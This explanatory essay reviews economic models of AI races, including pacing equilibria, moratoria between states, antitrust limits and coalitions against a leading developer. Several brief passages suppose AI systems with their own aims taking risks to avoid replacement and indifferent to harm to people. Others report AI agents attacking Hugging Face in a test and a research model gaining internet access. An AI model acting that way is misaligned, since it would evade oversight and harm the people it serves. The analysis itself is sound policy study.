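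People also take such risks in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game with 341 participants who could develop AI safely or unsafely. They often chose the unsafe option, even in the version where the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. The stakes were obviously nothing like a real catastrophe, so the game is better evidence of how competition affects people than of how much danger a government would accept. (AI models that play a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) choose more extreme strategies than people do.)

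A follower can also respond to danger by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantages of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience. Waiting makes sense if the leader's mistakes are survivable and there is still a market to enter afterwards.

### Why firms may race even if they expect to lose by it

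A firm can stop losing money by quitting a patent race, but if a race could end in catastrophe, a firm that quits still faces the danger its rivals create.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure affects the race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

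They also find a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above it, firms expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

For example, suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, doom is worth −60 to every firm, and three equal firms are racing with a 70% chance of doom. Each firm can expect 10 from its chance of winning safely and −42 from doom, for a total of −32. A firm that quits alone, lowering the chance of doom to 65%, can expect −39. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but each would do worse by quitting alone.

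Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, more resources can make the race safer because firms spend more on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between three firms more dangerous but a race between ten safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers or a cautious public project can sometimes help. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

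Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the problem, but adding more makes everyone less reckless, presumably because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so less reason to risk its survival. The effect of adding competitors depends on whether the danger comes from the total amount of racing, from each competitor's own project, or only from the winner's.

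Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest. In his scenario, three labs race through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the labs' desire to win and the rest to the harm each lab ignores because it falls on others. If racing carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the desire to win accounts for 44% of the difference. The starting figures are assumptions, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the two causes.

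In Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each added lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates. He also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. Real labs fall well short of this because they delay publication and keep some of their work private.

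### Which race AI resembles

So far AI looks more like a market with continuing profits than a patent race. Companies in second or third place still sell their models, and first place has changed hands many times. When Meta fell far behind in 2025, it hired more researchers, whereas a follower in the simplest patent race would have quit. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. Aghion's model, in which companies try hardest when they are close, is therefore the best guide to ordinary commercial competition.

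A fast takeoff could change that. If the first company to automate its research pulled far ahead within weeks, second place might soon be worth very little. Followers would then have more reason to quit or take bigger risks. They might start taking those risks well before the takeoff, once they began to expect one.

Public tests show that the leading companies are close, but not what each has in its laboratory. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a visible near-tie is the most dangerous position if small advantages reliably decide the race. They may not yet do so in AI, where the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5 suggested that more computing power doesn't reliably put a company first. Small advantages would decide the race more reliably if progress became easier to predict, or if AI systems took over the research and turned computing power directly into progress.

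American and Chinese companies form a crowded field, but each government could merge its country's companies into a single national project. Having fewer racers usually lowers the risk, but governments might mind losing far more than companies do. In the 2013 formula with a fixed visible lead, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety, unless the lead is more than 0.5. Mergers could therefore make the race more dangerous if they replaced commercial rivalry with hostility between states.

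All of these models also assume that each side chooses its precautions only once. In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms respond to each other over time, which can make restraint possible when the danger is great enough.

If the contenders are AI systems with aims of their own, they may not value the outcomes as people do. An AI that expects its developer to replace it if it falls behind has little to lose by taking risks. An AI whose rival has similar aims might not mind losing. The teams in Armstrong's model take precautions only because a disaster would hurt them too, but a disaster for people might not hurt an AI.

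## When a shared danger leads rivals to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. In their two models, a disaster would end both firms' profits, so self-interest can make both slow down. Whether it does depends on how great the danger is and how much each firm can see of the other.

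### Keeping level with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm can change its speed at any time, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the risk may increase with the distance. Pausing therefore doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up with that firm's capability.

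In the model, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Since α is assumed to be larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow by only g(α − β). Racing therefore brings extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β) a year, at the price of a yearly risk of disaster, λ. If λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, both firms prefer pacing when

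λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.2, they prefer pacing once the risk is at least 10% a year.

Firms that prefer pacing won't necessarily end up doing it. Pacing can be an equilibrium when the risk is at least the same 10%, for example if each firm keeps to the threshold as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. But racing also remains an equilibrium at risks up to a higher level, (1 − g)α. This is the growth a leader loses by slowing down when its rival races regardless, with no restraint from the rival to offset the loss.

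The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, so the higher cutoff is 20%. It shows each firm's expected profits as a multiple of this year's, with future profits discounted at 30% a year.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing |

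At a risk of 15%, both firms would be 25% better off pacing, yet they might still race because each expects the other to. Fiercer competition widens the range of risks where this can happen. If α were 0.8 and β 0.6, firms would still prefer pacing from a risk of 10%, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 40%. With the original profits, faster safety work (g at 0.8) would narrow the range to between 4% and 8%.

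If one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may race on to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they pace together. The leader gives up its lead because the safe profits that follow are worth more to it.

Rivals slow down together only if safety isn't too far behind. In the 15% example, two evenly matched firms would wait for the threshold to catch up if they were above it by up to about six months of full-speed work, a gap that safety research would take a year to close. If they were further ahead, they would race on, because waiting would mean losing growth while the danger continued. Two firms that would have willingly slowed down at the start may therefore no longer do so once they are too far above the threshold.

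Slowing down for a rival that won't reciprocate can do the leader little harm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that kept to the threshold until its rival caught up, and then found the rival still racing, earned only 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. But such decisions are harder in reality than in the model, where both firms know where the threshold is. Nobody can currently measure how far AI capability is ahead of safety, and rival companies may sincerely disagree about it.

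### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh study the effect of unreleased models by assuming that a new model becomes visible, earns money and causes danger only after a fixed delay. This lets a firm cheat for the whole delay before its rival responds, and keep the lead it has built.

In the example above, where the risk is 12% a year, pacing is possible with a delay of up to about 13 months. The limit is only six months at 11%, and slightly more than three years at 15%. At 20% or more, pacing is possible with any delay, but below 10% it isn't possible even with a very short one. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely great enough to make restraint worthwhile.

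A delay also does more harm when research speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a firm could do five years of present-day work during a six-month delay. If safety research didn't speed up as well, g would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 relative to the new pace. Firms would then prefer pacing only at a risk of 19%, up from 10%, for each stretch of progress that now takes a year. This wouldn't happen if AI systems did safety research as quickly as other research.

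Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased models. The evaluators would have to tell rivals how fast a company is moving without revealing how it does so. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how hard that can be.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops advancing the technology can never start again. The danger comes from advancing it further, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning money from the technology they already have.

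If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. Past that point, a firm would prefer to stop even if its rival had already stopped. The first firm to stop there knows the other will follow, so it isn't afraid to go first.

That point can still be very dangerous. Suppose the risk starts at 5% a year and doubles annually, with α at 0.4 and β at 0.2 as before. The firms stop after three years, when the risk has reached 40% a year and the cumulative chance of disaster is also 40%. If they could commit to a joint stopping date, they would choose the end of the second year, when the cumulative chance is 19%. They continue for the extra year because neither firm counts the profit its progress takes from the other.

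When firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. In the main numerical example, disaster comes after one year of racing on average, yet endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Slow detection is therefore a weak obstacle to stopping in this example, as long as each firm knows that the other is rational.

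Distrust is a greater obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With an average detection delay of two years, the same example gives three zones of trust:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
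| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These trust levels look low because racing in this example is almost suicidal. If disaster took 20 months on average instead of 12, the firms would race until disaster unless each saw at least a 38% chance that the other was rational. Companies that think the danger is moderate therefore need much more trust in each other to slow down than companies that think it is extreme.

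A modest improvement in monitoring can even make things worse, though a large one could undo the harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can still stop together. If it arrives somewhat sooner, neither stops, because each would rather keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. If news takes less than about seven months, a firm can stop first, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

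Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. A high but steady danger then makes firms less willing to stop, because they have less of a future to protect.

### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant mental work. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

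Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A pausing state can also win, and its AI is then completely safe, so "pausing" here is closer to very careful development than to a ban.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Let p be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. It prefers to keep a mutual pause if

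C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (1 − p) − 1

Here s is the safety of racing (0.85), and σ measures how uncertain the states are about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The table applies this condition and the corresponding one for racing, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's advantage | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A mutual race is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
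| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | Never stable |

If neither state is ahead and a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, racing is the only stable outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the states could either race or pause, the case called Trust. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause whatever the other did, the case called Safe Harmony.

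A clear lead produces a fourth world, Subversion. When the leader's advantage is 0.3 and C is below 3.9, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The follower races, which raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. In the Armstrong model, a large lead made the world safer, but here the follower can win, and it blocks a moratorium.

Reducing W to 0.7, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI, lowers the requirement for level states from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has the same effect. The assumed risk matters even more. If racing carried a 50% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, level states could sustain a pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing.

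Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, and cite expert statements, polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up. This is weak evidence about C, because C is a ratio that also depends on how much governments expect to gain from winning. If they now expect to gain more, they may be no closer to a moratorium than before.

### What happened in 2026

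In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters a great deal when racing and slowing down together are both equilibria, because each rival's best choice then depends on what it expects the others to do.

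Amodei made his own proposal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. He set out three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
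3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day.

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't exploit it. But assurance wouldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, since each side would gain by cheating even if it knew the other would cooperate. If assurance is what the companies lack, they are closer to the Trust world, and verification could be enough for them to slow down.

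So far, companies have slowed down separately. Amodei (2026) announced in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He attributes the delay mainly to work on alignment and on the security of the model's weights, and says that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

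At the usual pace, six weeks of progress adds 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median of two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). This is roughly what Fudenberg and Koh's first model would predict, because when only one of two level firms slows down, the other still advances the frontier at full speed.

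OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both companies still released new flagship models in November.

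These pauses are better evidence about trust than about pacing. They show that each company will sometimes stop even when stopping hurts it, which should ease its rival's fear that it never would. But OpenAI's second pause responded to a problem of its own, and Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on anything OpenAI did. It would be stronger evidence if a company had the chance to pull ahead while its rival paused and chose not to.

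Some people at the companies were already sceptical of acting alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats an earlier company warning, apparently from Anthropic, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the missing wider deliberation.

### Whether slowing down protects the leaders' profits

Critics suspect a commercial motive behind Amodei's proposal to slow the race. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made the proposal. He also doesn't think the industry should police itself.

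Fudenberg and Koh's formula shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Firms prefer pacing once the risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). If α and β are nearly equal, so that each firm's gains come almost entirely at the other's expense, this threshold is close to zero, and the firms would prefer to slow down over even a trivial danger. The model also leaves out development costs, and a joint slowdown could save companies billions on training. Rivals' agreement that AI should slow down is therefore poor evidence that the danger is great.

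In the model, firms slow down out of self-interest even when the danger is severe, because a disaster would end their profits. Their slowing down therefore doesn't show that the danger is small. Martin mentions that AI stocks fell after the September announcements, but this doesn't settle whether a slowdown benefits AI developers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, and a slowdown could hurt chipmakers while helping the companies that buy the chips.

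Whether pacing protects the leaders depends a lot on the kind of limit. If every company has to move at half speed, a follower four months behind will need eight months to reach the leader's present level. If the limit is instead a ceiling on capability that rises as safety improves, as in the pacing strategy, followers can work at full speed until they reach it, and the leader loses its advantage. Expensive audits and licences would hinder small companies under either limit, unless the rules applied only to the most capable models.

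Competition law makes a direct agreement between rivals to slow down risky. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Authorities have also pursued agreements to limit technical progress. The Justice Department sued American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

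Those agreements harmed the public, but AI companies would say that theirs protected it. The 1978 ruling suggests that an American court might refuse to consider that difference. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until the government takes the lead. Companies can also slow down without an exemption. A company is free to delay its own models, and it can generally respond to a rival's public actions as long as the two have no agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy requires only that. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, which would address both the legal problem and the fear of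 cheating. Amodei's November essay proposes such legislation, including risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

### The United States and China

A law in the United States or China alone would leave the other free to race. The two countries have started to talk, though not about how fast to develop AI. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

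President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

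An incident channel could still help. If each government learned of the other's accidents, both might see a loss of control as more harmful, which in Roussel's model makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. But neither government could tell from news of accidents whether the other had slowed down. To find out, they would need a way to check each other's data centres or training runs.

They also disagree about who should be ahead at the end. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls on chips, and he argued in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower slows down only after it has caught up. A speed limit that applied equally to both countries would preserve the capability gap, and halving the speed would lengthen China's delay from seven months to 14. China would have reason to accept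 such a limit only if it greatly feared a disaster or received something valuable in return.

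## When weaker rivals can form a coalition that lasts

Suppose three parties have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The leader is stronger than either rival, but any two together can beat the third. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow used triads like this to predict who would ally with whom. Shenoy (1978) put Caplow's theory into mathematical form in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*.

Caplow assumed that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths and that each party wants to control as many of the others as it can. A winning coalition controls the party it leaves out, and inside the coalition the stronger member controls the weaker one. Shenoy measures each party's power by its share of the total control.

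| Coalition | Power of 5 | Power of 4 | Power of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 and 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 and 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The strongest party (5) is happy with either partner, but the middle party (4) does better with the weakest (3) than with the strongest. Because both would want the weakest party as a partner, Caplow predicts that it will be on the winning side, though his theory doesn't determine which of the other two it will join. One of the two likely coalitions includes the leader, so being strongest doesn't automatically unite the others against it.

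If the leader is stronger than both rivals combined, Caplow expects no coalition, because the rivals would gain nothing from one and the leader doesn't need one. If the leader is exactly as strong as the two combined, they can block it but not control it, and he expects one of them to join the leader instead.

### Whether the winners would turn on each other

In Caplow's theory, the weaker ally accepts being controlled by its partner. It would be much more reluctant to join if the partner could get rid of it after they won. In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this problem with dictatorships in mind, where no court can enforce a bargain between powerful people.

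In one model, a group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else, and no earlier promise binds it. A group with more than half of the survivors' strength can then eliminate the other survivors. Since everyone looks ahead, a party joins only a coalition that won't eliminate it later. A coalition lasts if no smaller group inside it could eliminate the other members and then last itself.

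If three rivals have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the result is deadlock. If the two weaker rivals defeated the strongest, the one with strength 4 would have more than half of the remaining strength and could eliminate the weakest. The weakest rival foresees this and refuses to join. The other two possible coalitions fail for the same reason.

If a fourth party has a strength of 10, none of the others wants to be its ally, because it could afterwards eliminate any one or two partners, even those with strengths of 4 and 5 together. But the three weaker parties have a combined strength of 12, enough to defeat it. If they do, they return to the deadlock that kept each of them safe, so they can unite without trusting each other.

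Three followers can therefore form a lasting coalition where two usually can't. Two can do so only if they are exactly equal, for example if the leader has a strength of 4 and each follower has 3. Together they beat the leader, and afterwards neither can defeat the other. If one follower had a strength of 3.1, the weaker one would refuse to join and the deadlock would return. Larger coalitions aren't always more stable. Among five almost equal parties, any three could eliminate the other two and then hold each other in check, so a coalition of all five wouldn't last.

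The model also covers contests that take more than a bare majority to win. Members of the winning coalition share the gains in proportion to their strength, so each prefers the weakest coalition that will win and last. With three rivals of strengths 5, 4 and 3, the winning coalition changes erratically as the required majority rises.

| Share of total strength needed to win | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 50% | Deadlock |
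| 56% | 5 and 4 eliminate 3 |
| 58% | 4 and 3 eliminate 5 |
| 60% | 5 and 4 eliminate 3 |
| 65% | 5 and 3 eliminate 4 |
| 70% | 5 and 4 eliminate 3 |
| 80% | Deadlock |

The two followers unite against the leader only if the required share is between about 57.1% and 58.3%. Nobody could measure the strength of AI developers that precisely, so the model is a poor tool for predicting particular coalitions. The general lesson that followers need to know what will protect them from each other once the leader is gone is more robust.

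Companies in the same country have that protection today, because courts and competition authorities would stop one from destroying another by force. States have much less protection from one another. AI systems with aims of their own might have none, unless they could bind themselves to agreements in ways that people can't.

### What holds a balance of power in place

In a 1989 book on the balance of power, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system of states has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others.

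The triad of 5, 4 and 3 shows why the difference matters. If the two stronger members threaten to divide up the weakest, the weakest could respond by giving one unit of its strength to the leader, making the strengths 6, 4 and 2. The leader then has exactly half of the total, so it can't win alone, and the other two can't beat it. The leader and the middle member could still defeat the weakest, but the middle member would never agree to split the gains. Any gain would give the leader more than half of the total, and it could then defeat the middle member.

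A weak party may survive by giving resources to the strongest, which can keep everyone's relative position from changing. A weak AI developer might similarly offer the leader chips or access to its customers. But this arrangement lasts only if nobody grows faster than the rest. If three parties have strengths of 6, 4 and 2, the leader already holds half the total, so slightly faster growth gives it a majority. Ordeshook and colleagues include both economic growth and preventive war in their theory. Growth is the bigger problem for any balance between AI developers, because their capabilities can double within a year.

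### Why allies hold back

Those models take each party's strength as given. In practice, a party also decides how much effort to put into a contest, and an alliance gives it two reasons to do less. It may leave the work to its ally, and it may expect a hard fight with that ally over the prize if they win.

Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, model this with three parties and one prize that only one of them can have. A party's chance of winning depends on its strength multiplied by its effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Allies first fight the outsider together, each choosing its own effort. If they win, they fight each other for the prize. Their equations give these results for strengths of 5, 4 and 3, with a prize worth 1:

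| Party | Chance of the prize, no alliance | Profit, no alliance | Chance of the prize if 4 and 3 ally | Profit if 4 and 3 ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.32 | 61% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.22 | 22% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.14 | 17% | 0.11 |

The allies' combined strength exceeds the leader's, yet their alliance makes the leader more likely to win. If the allies won, they would still have to fight each other for the prize, so it is worth less to each of them and they put less effort into defeating the leader. Esteban and Sákovics calculated the results for all distributions of strength and found that an alliance always benefited the outsider and that no two parties both wanted to ally.

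They also tried giving two equally strong potential allies similar aims, so that each would be fairly content if the other won. An alliance still formed only when their aims were identical. This is discouraging for companies or states that hope a shared outlook will hold them together.

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) separates the two reasons for holding back, using three equally strong parties, a prize of 450 and a cost proportional to effort. For comparison, the table adds two cases calculated with the same formula, one with no alliance and one in which the pair acts as a single party.

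| Arrangement | Chance that the pair wins | Pair's combined profit | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 67% | 100 | 50 |
| Allies split the prize equally | 33% | 100 | 200 |
| Allies fight over the prize | 20% | 27 | 288 |
| Pair merges into one party | 50% | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Even with a guaranteed equal split, the pair earns only what it would have earned without an alliance, because each ally relies on the other's effort. The outsider's profit quadruples. A full merger removes both problems, but the gain is small because the merged party has no extra strength in this model.

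People don't hold back as much as the theory predicts. Ke and colleagues had students in Munich play these contests for money. In theory, allies who expect to fight each other later should put in 18 units of effort between them, compared with 50 if they will share the prize. The students put in much more than predicted, and about as much whether or not they expected a later fight. But once they had beaten the outsider, allies fought each other about as hard as strangers did.

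In a later experiment, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) let victorious allies choose between sharing and fighting each other. The allies fought more often if peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts. When they expected to fight each other, they did worse against the outsider, which fits the theory better than the earlier result. Non-binding promises not to attack each other did not affect whether they settled peacefully.

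The students in these laboratory experiments had no long relationship to protect and little to lose. The experiments still show that people can be enthusiastic about a common fight and completely fail to agree on what comes after it. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise failed to agree once Germany was defeated.

### When an alliance pays anyway

Alliances are common in practice, so economists have looked for what the pessimistic models leave out. In earlier work, Esteban and Sákovics found that two parties may ally against a third if they can share the prize without fighting each other, at least when the third is much weaker than the two combined. This helps explain why the strong combine against the weak, but it is less encouraging for followers who want to combine against a leader.

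A richer ally can sometimes buy peace within the alliance. Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, describe a model by Kai Konrad and Wolfgang Leininger in which one member of the alliance pays the others after victory, and the prospect of payment is enough to get full effort from everyone. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, found that limits on what each party can spend may also make an alliance worthwhile, if the limits are neither very tight nor very loose. AI developers face such a limit when chips are scarce. Konrad, in *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, also considers how allies exchange information and how people prefer their own group.

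In *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, Niou and Zeigler change what the parties are fighting for. Each party starts with resources and can spend some of them on fighting. If the allies win, they keep what they have left and divide the loser's remaining resources in proportion to what each contributed.

In their equations, when two of three equal parties form an alliance, each ally ends up about 11% better off than in a fight of all against all. The outsider gains far more, because each ally spends less than half as much on fighting as it would alone. If the parties have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, an alliance between the two weaker ones leaves the middle party about 27% better off and the weakest about 3% worse off. The middle party could easily compensate the weakest for this loss, but the weakest would have to believe that the payment would come.

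Niou and Zeigler then allow for rivalry inside the alliance. A party commits more to the fight when it fears its ally, which makes the alliance more likely to win. The weaker ally commits a larger share of its resources than the stronger one. But this distrust can also make the alliance less likely to survive.

The pessimistic and optimistic models differ mainly in whether the allies can keep what they already own. If followers only want to stop the leader from dominating them and then resume normal business, their situation is closer to Niou and Zeigler's model, and an alliance can be worthwhile. If they believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control everything, they are competing for a single prize that they can't divide. That belief would make them fear the leader more, but it would also make it harder for them to unite.

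### Whether AI capability adds up

Whether a coalition can outweigh a leader depends on what its members are combining. Two armies of 3,000 soldiers make an army of 6,000, but combining two AI models that each score 150 on a benchmark doesn't make a model that scores 300.

One formula covers the range of possibilities. If two parties have strengths a and b, let their combined strength be

(aᵏ + bᵏ)^(1/k)

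When k is 1, the two parties' strengths add. When k is below 1, their combined strength is greater than the sum. As k rises above 1, combining helps less, until the pair is only as strong as its stronger member. The table shows this for followers with strengths of 4 and 3 who face a leader with a strength of 5.

| k | Combined strength | Result against the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8.8 | Clearly ahead |
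| 1 | 7 | Ahead |
| 1.5 | 5.6 | Slightly ahead |
| 2 | 5 | Level |
| Very large | 4 | Behind |

Konishi and Pan use the same formula to combine allies' efforts, with k between 0 and 1. If k is close to 1, the benefit of combining is too small to make up for free-riding and the later fight, so members leave. If k is close to 0, everyone wants to join the biggest alliance, leaving nobody to oppose. For values in between, two alliances of similar size can form, and their members do better than they would alone. So an alliance may need its members' combined strength to be greater than the sum of their separate strengths.

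Rivals that pool their **computing power** get nearly the sum of what each has. Two companies with the same number of chips can together run twice as many copies of a model as either could alone. Training one large model together is harder because chips in different places have to exchange huge amounts of data, but the resulting loss is an engineering problem.

**Ideas** add to a coalition's total only if its other members don't already have them. Suppose two developers each know 1,000 useful ideas and 800 of them are the same. Together they know 1,200, 20% more than either knew alone. In the formula, this corresponds to a k of 3.8. Followers who have learned mostly from the same papers and the same leader will know many of the same ideas, so they would gain little by pooling them. Developers who have worked in secret for a long time would gain more.

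Rivals gain least from pooling **finished models**. Suppose two models each solve 60% of a set of problems, and somebody can check the answers. Together they will solve 84% if their failures are unrelated, but still only 60% if they fail on the same problems. In both cases, pooling doesn't help the coalition with problems that neither model can solve.

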